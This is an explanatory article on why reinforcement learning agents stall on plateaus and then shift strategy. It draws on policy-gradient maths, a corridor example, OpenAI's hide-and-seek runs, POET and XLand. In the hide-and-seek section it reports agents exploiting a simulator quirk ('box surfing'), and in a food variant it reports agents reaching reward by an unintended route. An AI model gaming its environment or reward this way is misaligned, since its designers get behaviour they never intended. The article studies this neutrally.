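# Why reinforcement learning agents break out of poor strategies after long plateaus

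## What does it mean for a learning agent to be stuck?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Progress is often uneven. An agent may settle on a mediocre way of playing, keep roughly the same score for millions of attempts, and then move to a much better one in a fraction of that time. A plateau is a long period of training in which performance barely changes before it rises again. The change at the end of a plateau counts as a strategy shift if the new behaviour differs in kind from the old and the transition is short compared with the plateau.

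An agent on a plateau can look stuck for different reasons, which call for different remedies. This section defines a few terms and works through one example to distinguish these cases.

### The learning loop

Training runs in episodes, each a single attempt at the task, such as one game or one walk through a maze. At every step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy here is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. Training aims to maximize the expected return, and regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the return of the current policy.

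Policy gradient methods pursue that aim by small steps uphill. They run the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimate for each parameter of the policy whether a slight increase would raise or lower the expected return, shift all the parameters a little in the improving direction, and start again with fresh episodes. In their basic form they are on-policy, which means that they learn only from experience that the current policy generates. Many use a "softmax" policy, in which every action has a score and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. For this case *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the slope of the expected return with respect to the score of action a in state s:

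1/(1 − γ) × d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s,a)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in that state, and the advantage A(s,a) is how much better a is than the policy's average choice there. Because these terms multiply, an action with a large advantage can still gain almost no probability if the policy rarely reaches the state or rarely picks the action there.

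A learning agent must therefore balance exploitation, which is taking the action that looks best on present evidence, against exploration, which is taking actions partly for what they may reveal. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) adds that an action can be worth taking even if it yields no immediate reward or information, provided it leads to a state where the agent can learn something. This matters in long tasks, but a plain policy gradient agent does no such planning. It explores only through the randomness of its policy, and that randomness usually shrinks as training goes on.

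### A corridor with five decisions

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and faces five decisions in a row, each to go on or to turn back. Turning back at the first decision pays 1. Turning back at any later one pays 0. Going on five times pays 10. The agent has no world model, that is, no internal representation from which it could predict the consequences of its actions. Its entire policy consists of five numbers, p1 to p5, the probabilities of going on. Without discounting, the expected return is

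J = (1 − p1) + 10·p1·p2·p3·p4·p5

If every p starts at 0.5, one episode in 32 reaches the far end, and J is about 0.81. The derivative of J with respect to p1 is −1 + 10·p2·p3·p4·p5, which comes to −1 + 0.625 = −0.375. A gradient step therefore makes the agent turn back more often at the first decision, although the best policy never turns back at all. A reward whose immediate gradient leads away from the best strategy is called a deceptive reward. The term doesn't mean that the payments are false. The derivative measures the value of going on given the other four probabilities as they stand, and going on is a bad first move for an agent that will probably turn back later. The derivative becomes positive only when the product of the other four probabilities exceeds 0.1, which for equal probabilities means that each exceeds about 0.56.

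Whether the deception lasts depends on how fast p1 falls compared with how fast the other four rise. They rise because going on at a later decision never reduces the reward (the derivative for each is +0.625 at the start). If the agent follows the exact gradient in very small steps from 0.5, the other four pass 0.56 when p1 has dropped only to about 0.48. Then p1 starts to rise, and the agent learns to walk to the end.

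Starting every p at 0.3 gives the opposite result. The derivative for p1 is −0.92, while for each of the others it is only +0.08. As p1 falls, the derivative for the others shrinks further because the agent reaches the later decisions less often. With a softmax policy, p1 sinks to about 0.003 before the other four reach 0.56, and they need roughly 500 times as many updates to get there as they did from 0.5. Meanwhile, J climbs from 0.72 to almost exactly 1 and stays there, so on a chart the agent appears to have finished learning.

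A real agent also has to estimate the gradient from episodes. When p1 has fallen to 0.01, the other four probabilities are near 0.4, and about one episode in 3,900 reaches the far end. A batch of a thousand episodes will usually contain no success, and in such a batch continuing at the first decision appears to bring only losses.

### Three conditions behind the same flat line

The corridor, with small changes, produces each of the conditions that a flat learning curve can hide:

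- A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a distant policy has a higher return. Set p1 to exactly 0 and leave the other four below 0.56. Raising p1 slightly lowers the return, and changing the others does nothing, since the agent never gets to them.
- A saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads to improvement. Keep p1 at 0 and put the product of the other four at exactly 0.1. All five derivatives vanish, yet raising all five probabilities together increases the return. Flat regions, where the gradient is tiny without being zero, have the same practical effect: learning continues, but very slowly.
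- Informative data can be missing because the policy never reaches the better outcome. Lengthen the corridor to forty decisions, each at even odds, and about one episode in a trillion arrives at the end. Nothing in the agent's experience indicates that the 10 exists.

Local optima occur even in very small problems. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, built a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They computed the gradient exactly, which removed sampling noise, but about 25% of random starting points still led to the worse corner. The return dipped into a sharp valley along the straight line through parameter space from the worse solution to the better one.

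Flat regions come partly from the softmax. When a policy is nearly certain of its choice, π(a|s) is close to zero for every other action, and so is the slope. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) points out that these flat regions can make convergence arbitrarily slow, depending on where training starts, as happened in the corridor when it started from 0.3. Saddle points can arise when an agent learns several things at once, and *Ray Interference* (2019) finds plateaus near them.

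*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy, with a separate score for every action in every state, eventually reaches the best policy from any starting parameters. The proof requires that episodes have a positive probability of starting in every state. Episodes in the corridor always start at the first decision, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also gives no limit on how long learning takes, and the paper includes a conjecture that the time grows exponentially in quantities such as the number of states.

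As an example of missing data, the same source analyses a chain of states with four actions in each, only one of which leads towards a reward at the end. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is exponentially small in the length of the chain, and so are many of the higher derivatives that an algorithm might use to detect a way out. *Curious Explorer* (2021) reports a similar problem in experiments on a series of crossroads with traps. The task was easy at a depth of 5, but at a depth of 20, REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, obtained no reward, even with an added exploration scheme.

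This result makes it harder to distinguish a flat region from a lack of data. Even the exact gradient is zero for a policy that never visits the reward, so the lack of data shows up as flatness in the landscape. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) separates the two questions by assuming exact gradients and setting exploration aside. That is sensible for a proof, but someone watching a training run can't do the same.

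### Telling them apart in practice

One approach is to test policies close to the current one. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) explains that a point of zero gradient is a maximum if the curvature is negative in every direction, and a saddle if it is positive in some directions and negative in others. Ahmed and colleagues apply this idea by moving the policy a short distance forwards and backwards along random directions in parameter space and recording how the return changes each time. If both moves lower the return in every direction tested, the policy is probably at a local optimum. If both moves raise it in some directions and lower it in others, the point is a saddle. If neither move changes the return in any direction, the region is flat.

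At the worse corner of their grid, Ahmed and colleagues found a negligible gradient and small, strictly negative curvature. This point is a local optimum that is also very flat, so these categories overlap. They used their method on policies with hundreds of parameters, and they acknowledge that in a larger network a handful of random directions may well miss the few that lead to improvement. Deep networks have far more parameters, so failing to find an improving direction is weak evidence that none exists.

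A second measurement uses the agent's data instead of the landscape. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the policy's average return with the return of the best action sequence in the agent's past experience. A large gap means the agent found a good strategy but failed to learn it, which is an optimisation problem, while if the two returns are close, the agent never found anything much better and the problem is exploration. Across several environments and algorithms, Berseth reports that the best experience was two to three times as good as the learned policy, and concludes that failure to exploit good experience is often the larger problem.

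In a corridor with five decisions and every p at 0.5, the agent will almost certainly collect a 10 within its first few hundred episodes, so if it later settles at a return of 1, the comparison shows a large gap. With forty decisions, the best recorded episode returns 1, so there is no gap. Berseth defines the measure for deterministic environments, where replaying a sequence of actions reproduces its return; in other environments, the best episode may have scored well by luck. Any policy that acts at random will also sometimes beat its own average, so a modest gap is weak evidence that the agent is stuck.

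The crudest test of whether an agent is stuck is to make it act randomly more often. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes an agent for the Atari game Seaquest that kept repeating a low score under a fixed exploration rate and escaped when a simple rule increased exploration. Such an escape shows that random deviations could reach the better behaviour. Failure is harder to interpret, because moderate randomness is also unlikely to get an agent through a corridor that requires forty correct decisions.

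Some flat learning curves fit none of these descriptions. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that for certain tasks, the return changes so jaggedly with the policy's parameters that there is no gradient to estimate. Training can then fail even on standard control problems with known solutions.

### When the task has no end

A flat learning curve doesn't indicate a problem if the agent has already reached the best achievable return. In the corridor, that return is clearly 10, but many of the environments where researchers look for strategy shifts have no obvious maximum. These environments are usually called open-ended, meaning that they keep offering new things to learn and have no fixed final task. The term has proved hard to define precisely.

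In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict a system's later products, such as policies, from its earlier ones. The system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable. Novelty means that whenever the observer stops learning, a less predictable product is still to come. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always improves the prediction. A television showing random noise isn't novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it isn't learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next. Under this definition, a system can also be open-ended for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained on billions of variants of simulated 3D tasks, whose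 novelty began to level off after about a month because of limits in the task space and the size of the network.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without getting any better, so they base their definition on reward. The "bit-equivalent" of a level of expected reward is the minimum amount of information about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose actions that achieve it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity, averaged over time, growing in proportion to the time elapsed, so that better performance always requires more useful knowledge and the agent can always acquire it. Neither large rewards nor an endless supply of facts is enough to make an environment open-ended. With a finite set of N actions, for instance, the bit-equivalent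 can never exceed log N. The corridor is therefore not open-ended when treated as a single choice among six plans (turn back at one of the five decisions, or never), because its bit-equivalent can never exceed log 6.

The newer definition ties open-endedness to improvement, which is what matters when asking whether an agent is stuck. However, Zhu and Van Roy develop it only for bandits, problems in which an action affects the immediate reward and nothing afterwards, and they leave environments with changing states to later work. The definition doesn't yet cover environments where an early step makes later ones possible, so for those we have to use the looser notion of novelty and learnability.

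### Reading a learning curve

The curve itself can mislead, in two opposite directions.

Researchers commonly average several training runs into one line, which can hide sudden jumps in individual runs. The charts in *Curious Explorer* each combine ten runs. Suppose ten runs each stay at a return of 1 and then jump instantly to 10, the first after one million episodes, the second after two million, and so on. The average climbs in small, even steps over nine million episodes. Halfway up it passes 5.5, a return that no run ever has. The standard deviation between runs is 4.5 at that point, which hints at the jumps, but only the individual curves show them.

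Psychologists have long known that averaging can hide sudden changes in individual learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites the learning theorist Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve, and adds that a group average blends learners who have discovered a rule with learners who have not. In animal research, *Slow or sudden* attributes the view that learning is slow and gradual partly to averaging. Individual records look less gradual. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* found that most transitions between performance levels in twenty rodents took about 10 to 20 trials. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) found that several joined pieces fitted 25,280 human learning curves better than one smooth curve did, even after a correction for the extra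 complexity. These studies don't show that artificial agents learn in jumps, but averaging can hide jumps in their learning too, so a smooth average curve is not evidence that they learn gradually.

A logarithmic time axis causes the opposite error. Each tenfold increase in episodes gets the same width, so an axis from one to ten million episodes has seven equal parts, and the last part holds 90% of the training. If an agent's return rises at a constant rate from 0 to 10 over those ten million episodes, it reaches only 1 after the first million. The line is therefore nearly flat for six sevenths of the chart and then climbs steeply, which looks like a plateau and a sudden escape even though the pace of learning never changed. Counting episodes avoids this mistake. If a plateau ends at one million episodes and the transition lasts until ten million, the transition is nine times as long as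 the plateau, so it is not a strategy shift, even if it looks abrupt on the chart.

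## What drove the best-recorded strategy shifts?

In the best-recorded strategy shifts, the task changed during training, either because the opponents were learning too or because a program kept generating new tasks. The corridor stays the same while the agent learns, so an agent that has settled for a return of 1 can keep collecting it indefinitely. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed record of these shifts, from a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI.

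### Six phases of hide-and-seek

Two teams, hiders and seekers, each with one to three simulated agents, share an area with randomly generated rooms and walls, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and no agent receives a reward. On each later step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, while the seekers receive the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so agents aren't rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

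The agents learned by self-play, training against opponents that were learning at the same time. Baker and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard policy gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. Hiders and seekers shared one set of network parameters. The agents explored through the randomness of their policy, which a small bonus helped to preserve.

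At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to use the preparation phase to build a shelter by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers couldn't get in for another 75 million episodes, until they learned to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump inside. The hiders responded within about 10 million episodes by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything.

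Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last phase. They kept training, and after about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers started to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets agents apply a force to themselves even when they are off the ground, so an agent that holds on to the box beneath it moves the box too. In response, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

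These counts are approximate. By the intervals, ramp defence appeared after about 110 million episodes, but the same paper elsewhere gives 132.3 million for the default model. On either figure, the wait for box surfing was roughly twice as long as all the training before it. The counts show when each behaviour appeared but not how long each transition took. Ramp defence best fits the definition of a strategy shift, because the hiders had relied on shelters for about 75 million episodes and then changed their preparations within about 10 million episodes of the first ramp attacks.

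### How a good strategy stops paying

J(H, S) is the hiders' expected return when they follow policy H and the seekers follow policy S. The seekers' expected return is −J(H, S), ignoring the boundary penalty. Because J depends on both policies, an unchanged H can stop being a local optimum when S changes.

In hide-and-seek, a seeker whose opponents run around in the open wastes time by dragging a ramp, because it could spend those steps keeping the hiders in view. Once the hiders are in a closed shelter, the seeker gets −1 on every step unless it gets in, so it loses nothing by trying the ramp, which occasionally works. When seekers can use ramps reliably, the shelter loses much of its value, and the hiders benefit from spending preparation time moving ramps to the edge. Similarly, locking every box helps the hiders only against seekers who ride on boxes.

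A small change to the corridor shows how much this can achieve. Let turning back at the first decision pay c instead of 1, so that

J = c·(1 − p1) + 10·p1·p2·p3·p4·p5

With c, the reward for turning back, at 1 and every p starting at 0.3, the agent learned to turn back. If an opponent takes that reward away, c falls to 0 and the derivative with respect to p1 rises from −0.92 to 10·p2·p3·p4·p5 = +0.081. The remaining reward is not deceptive, so the agent learns to go on. However, learning can still be very slow because only about one episode in 400 reaches the far end, as before.

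The seekers were probably in a similar position after the first shelters appeared. They had little to lose by trying the ramps, but a ramp attack earns a reward only if every step succeeds, which may be why they needed 75 million episodes. The hiders had less to learn in order to respond, because they already knew how to drag and lock boxes. Baker and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the long wait for box surfing, which takes even more steps than climbing a ramp.

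An autocurriculum is a sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another. Nobody has to design the next task, and the opponents are usually at about the right level because they have trained for just as long.

### What the sequence depended on

Competition alone didn't guarantee six phases, because batch size also mattered. The default runs computed each gradient from 64,000 fragments of ten steps, about as much experience as 2,700 full episodes. Halving the batch barely changed the number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 fragments never converged. A likely reason is the sampling problem from the corridor, where a batch could easily contain no example of the rare success.

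The shifts also depended on the information given to the network that estimates future returns during training. In the default runs, it received the full state of the game, including objects the agents couldn't see. When Baker and colleagues hid those objects from the network too, agents trained with the same amount of computation never progressed beyond using ramps. Seemingly minor rule changes, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could also greatly increase the experience needed.

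They also reduced the randomness of the environment step by step, holding the batch size constant:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
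| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps new strategies to emerge, but in the table the number of phases fell only when the walls were removed. Fixing the team size and the boxes made no difference while the walls remained. Removing the walls makes the environment less varied, but it also makes shelters harder to build, because a hider needs fewer boxes to close off a corner than to build a shelter in the open. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

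In a variant with food, success depended sharply on the size of the area the hiders had to enclose. Hiders could earn extra reward by eating food that kept reappearing at different spots in a central square, but only while they were hidden, so the best plan was to build a shelter around the entire square. They learned to do this after about 15 billion samples when the square was one sixth as wide as the play area, and after about 45 billion when it was one fifth as wide. When it was one quarter as wide, they settled on a small shelter and ignored the food.

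### Skills that the reward doesn't show

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against box surfing. Baker and colleagues think this was because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. A team's reward may therefore not rise when it learns a new skill. A flat reward curve is also ambiguous, because both teams may have stopped learning or both may be improving at the same pace. The researchers identified the phases by watching the agents' behaviour and recording how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked.

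The researchers also trained agents on intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own experience, and compared their behaviour with that of the competing teams. One version rewarded agents for reaching rarely visited states. The other, random network distillation, rewarded them for observations on which a trained predictor still made large errors. The comparison measured how much agents and boxes moved. Counting visits produced the most movement when the count used only the boxes' positions on the floor. Box movement dropped substantially when the count also included rotation and velocity, or everything that one to three agents observed. With these full observations, random network distillation did slightly better than counting.

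According to Baker and colleagues, count-based exploration needs someone to choose the interesting features beforehand, whereas self-play doesn't. That is fair with respect to the reward, but people also chose the locks, ramps and box shapes, and some of those choices strongly affected training. Movement is also a crude measure, because an agent that pushes boxes around a lot may be no closer to building anything with them.

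Five tests measured whether the agents' abilities transferred to new tasks. In object counting, an agent watched boxes disappear behind walls and had to predict how many had gone to each side. In "lock and return" it had to find a box, lock it and go back to its starting point, and in "sequential lock" it had to lock four boxes in an order it could discover only by trying. In the two construction tests, it had to place boxes on marked sites or build a shelter around a cylinder.

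The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on both locking tests and on the marked sites than agents trained from scratch and agents pretrained by counting visits. They were slightly worse than the count-based agents at object counting. In shelter construction they reached the same final reward as agents trained from scratch but learned slightly more slowly, even though hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Agents from later phases did not reliably do better. Those from the sixth phase did 20% better than those from the first at lock and return, but object counting was best in the first phase and then worsened, and results on the construction tests depended little on the phase. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are too entangled with the original game to be easily reused.

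The shelter test also shows that an agent can learn to build a shelter without an opponent if the reward depends directly on the shelter. It is harder to judge whether the later strategies required opponents that kept changing. One test would be to freeze the hiders after they have learned to lock away the ramps, train new seekers against them from scratch, and see whether box surfing appears, but Baker and colleagues report no such experiment.

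### Obstacle courses that breed

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) compared training on a changing sequence of tasks with direct training. The agent is a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. It earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls, which also ends the episode. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

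POET maintains up to 20 courses, each with its own neural network to control the walker, and starts from a single flat course with a random network. It then repeats three operations:

1. It makes altered copies of courses whose walkers score at least 200, for example with a wider gap or a higher stump. It accepts a copy only if the walker's initial score there is between 50 and 300, and it gives priority to courses unlike those it has already produced. When the list is full, the oldest course drops out.
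2. It improves each walker on its own course by evolution strategies. This method tries 512 randomly perturbed versions of the network and shifts the parameters towards the versions that scored better, which amounts to estimating a gradient from whole episodes.
3. At intervals it tests the walkers from other courses, and if one of them does better than the resident, a copy takes the resident's place.

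For a direct comparison, Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained walkers on each from scratch with the same evolution strategies, making five attempts per course of up to 16,000 steps each. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 with high stumps, against the threshold of 230. The walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of an obstacle. A walker that stops keeps the reward it has collected, while one that fails a jump loses 100, so the immediate gradient leads towards stopping. Evolution strategies had already performed competently on the easier, standard version of the task.

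An ordinary curriculum did better than direct training. This control started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step towards the target, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. It often solved the courses that Wang and colleagues classed as "challenging", but gradually increasing the difficulty along the paths it took was not enough to solve the "very challenging" and "extremely challenging" ones.

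Without transferring walkers between courses, POET solved none of the extremely challenging ones. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward on its knees, a local optimum that earns a decent score there. At iteration 400, POET copied the walker to a new version of the course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright walker replaced the kneeling one on the flat course. It scored 349 after 3,000 iterations of training, whereas the kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training and never stood up. The flat course alone gave the kneeling walker no useful direction in which to change. The stumps made kneeling ineffective, and the skill the walker learned there also worked better on flat ground.

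These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The researchers selected the target courses after POET had solved them, so they couldn't have found a course that direct training could solve but POET couldn't. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee success on a target chosen beforehand. The curriculum control also received only as many training steps as the direct line of ancestors that led to POET's solution, which excludes the work spent on branches that contributed nothing. The experiment without transfers is the strongest evidence here because the reduced version also selected its own courses, which avoids the first problem. *Enhanced POET*, a 2020 follow-up, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation.

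### XLand

DeepMind applied a related idea to a much larger set of tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) define a task as a combination of a landscape, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each time step on which its goal is met, up to 900 steps.

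A filter chose training tasks to match the agent's current ability. It accepted a task only if the agent rarely scored high on it but usually did better than a policy of random actions, and if random actions earned little. Tasks outside this range would mostly have produced plateaus, because the agent had either nothing left to gain or no reward within reach. The filter's thresholds changed during training, as the system copied and varied the settings of its more successful agents. Each new generation of agents also learned by imitating the best agent of the previous generation.

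The first two generations used a modified reward, because the normal one discouraged experiments. The agent couldn't observe its reward directly, so any change it made to the world might turn the reward from 1 to 0 without its noticing. Under "self reward-play", the agent was rewarded whenever the normal reward changed in either direction, so it had to achieve the goal, undo it, and achieve it again. After two generations, it obtained at least some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but it was still clumsy, and its normalised score at the tenth percentile of tasks was only 23%. Training then switched to the normal reward, and by the fifth generation these figures had risen to 95% and 82%.

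Stooke and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed, and that adapting the tasks, rather than drawing them uniformly, was particularly important. When they trained the finished agent on a single new task, another 100 million steps, about half an hour, could greatly improve it, while a fresh network trained on the same task often failed completely. The finished agent had already received far more training, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of varied tasks from that of more experience.

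XLand provides more evidence about how agents avoid plateaus than about how they suddenly leave them. Its main results combine scores from thousands of tasks, which would obscure a jump in any one behaviour.

### Players that already know what a ramp is

If the seekers' long plateau came mainly from the difficulty of discovering ramps by chance, a player that already understands ramps should skip most of it. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played a version of hide-and-seek in which one hider and one seeker took turns acting. The model saw generated first-person images of the scene, without object coordinates, and acted by writing short Python programs. It learned through notes instead of further reinforcement learning. After each round of five games, it reviewed each role's attempts and added lessons to a playbook for the next round.

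The playbooks began empty. Hiders were building shelters from panels by round 4 (within about 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within about 50 games). In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

The abstract describes this as a substantial gain in learning efficiency over conventional reinforcement learning, which needs millions of rounds. Later in the paper, Chi and colleagues rightly caution against treating the numbers as a direct ratio. The 2019 agents started from random parameters, while GPT-6 Astra already had knowledge of objects and tools and may well have been trained on accounts of the original experiment. The evidence is a single recorded run, with no reported ramp defence or box surfing. It fits the idea that discovery was the main obstacle in 2019, but it doesn't test whether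 prior knowledge would also shorten the search for an exploit that people hadn't anticipated.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues examined the network at successive points in training and tested whether simple linear models could recover human chess concepts from its internal activity. They report that the network learned the values of the pieces first, then picked up basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of training steps. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games from different stages of training and found that AlphaZero improved mainly in handling material at first, and in king safety later.

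AlphaZero's burst of opening knowledge shows that self-play can produce rapid, ordered changes even when the rules stay fixed, but it wasn't an escape from a plateau because AlphaZero wasn't stuck beforehand. AlphaZero also searches ahead before each move, so it relies less on finding good moves by chance than the hide-and-seek agents did.

### Going round in circles

Training against changing opponents can also fail to produce lasting improvement. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both start with rock, and each trains only against the other's latest strategy. Both switch to paper and then to scissors. Each new strategy beats the one before it, but the third switch returns both players to rock.

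Something similar could happen in hide-and-seek if the seekers gave up on ramps. Locking the ramps would then only waste the hiders' time, so they might stop doing it and make ramps useful again. In the published runs, the hiders instead kept their old defences as they added new ones, and in the sixth phase they locked both the ramps and the boxes. The seekers may still have acted randomly enough to exploit ramps left unlocked, which would have given the hiders a reason to keep locking them, although Baker and colleagues don't investigate this.

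In self-play, reward is a poor measure of progress because it depends on the current opponent. Matches against earlier versions of the agent are more informative, but they should include versions from many points in training, since an agent that is cycling through the same strategies still beats its immediate predecessor. A single rating, such as the Elo score used in chess, can hide these cycles. Rock, paper and scissors would all receive the same rating, even though each beats one of the others.

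A common remedy is to train against a mixture of old and new opponents. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, every strategy has an expected return of zero, so switching brings no advantage. XLand added the best agent of each generation to the pool of players that later generations faced. Stooke and colleagues compare this approach to the league used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar. Agents lose reward if they forget how to beat an old strategy, but they won't necessarily find a new and better one.

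### The runs that never escape

All these cases are known because the agent's strategy changed in an interesting way. Suppose a hundred groups train agents whose performance stalls for a long time, ten of the agents eventually improve, and mostly those ten groups publish. Most of the published stalls would then end in improvement, although 90 of the original 100 did not. The word "plateau" adds to this impression, since people call a flat stretch a plateau only if performance later rises.

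The studies above include some of the missing failures. Besides the failures with small batches and the hiders that ignored the food, Baker and colleagues describe a game in which hiders had to protect food from seekers. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but no fort appeared. After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had instead learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still immobile and wall them in with boxes. This result would count as a failure in a study that tracked only the expected strategy, but as a success in one that described only the surprising outcome.

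Selection also distorts how long plateaus appear to last, because researchers can observe only the escapes that happen before training ends. If OpenAI had stopped its hide-and-seek runs at 300 million episodes, the published record would contain four phases, and ramp defence would appear to be the final strategy.

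## Why does learning stall and then speed up?

In hide-and-seek and POET, the agents changed strategy after the task changed. But an agent can also plateau and then improve suddenly when the task and exploration method stay the same, even if every gradient step moves it towards the better strategy. When the agent rarely takes a good action, the probability of that action grows very slowly at first, then faster as the agent takes it more often.

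### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and no choice affects later ones. The better action pays D more than the other. The policy has a single parameter θ and picks the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). This function is called the sigmoid, and it is what the softmax becomes when there are only two actions. The expected return equals the worse action's reward plus D·p. Since the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), the slope of the return is

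dJ/dθ = D·p(1 − p)

Under gradient flow, the limit of very small gradient steps, θ changes at a speed equal to this slope. To get the speed of p, multiply by the slope of the sigmoid once more:

dp/dt = D·p²(1 − p)²

The time needed to move from one probability to another is the change in the following expression between them:

(1/D) × [1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2·ln(p/(1 − p))]

With D = 1, moving from p = 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 1,013 time units, and moving from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 13. Nearly 90% of the first period passes before p reaches 0.01. The table compares these times with supervised learning, in which a teacher names the right action every time:

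| Rise in p | Policy gradient | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 13 | 10.2 |

The supervised learner follows dp/dt = p(1 − p)², which has one fewer factor of p than the policy gradient agent's equation because the teacher's information doesn't depend on how often the learner picks the right action. When p is small, the supervised learner's p grows exponentially, so its wait to reach 0.5 depends only on the logarithm of 1/p at the start. The policy gradient agent's wait is roughly proportional to 1/p at the start. Starting from 0.0001 instead of 0.001 makes the policy gradient agent's wait about ten times as long, but adds only about two time units to the supervised learner's.

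The gradient points toward the better action throughout this plateau, and D never changes. The agent isn't at a local optimum, and it doesn't strictly lack data, since it takes the better action once in a thousand tries. This would count as an optimisation problem under Berseth's comparison, because the agent's best experience is much better than its average.

As in the corridor, many batches contain no example of the better action, so individual runs may leave the plateau much earlier or later than the equation predicts.

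### How training can create a bad starting point

An untrained network usually spreads its choices too evenly to give the best action a starting probability of 0.001, but a network can have strong preferences from earlier training, as a language model does. With three or more actions, reinforcement learning itself can also lower the best action's probability.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions and exact gradients. In both runs, the policy initially chooses the third action 94% of the time. When the best action starts at 5% and the remaining action at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations. When those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the remaining action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

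An action's score rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If two actions are both better than the current average and one is five times as likely, the likelier one's score can rise faster even though its reward is lower. As the agent comes to favor that action, the average return rises and the best action's probability shrinks. The agent then faces something close to the two-action problem, with a small probability p of choosing the best action. The reward gap D between the two actions is often small too, and halving it doubles the wait.

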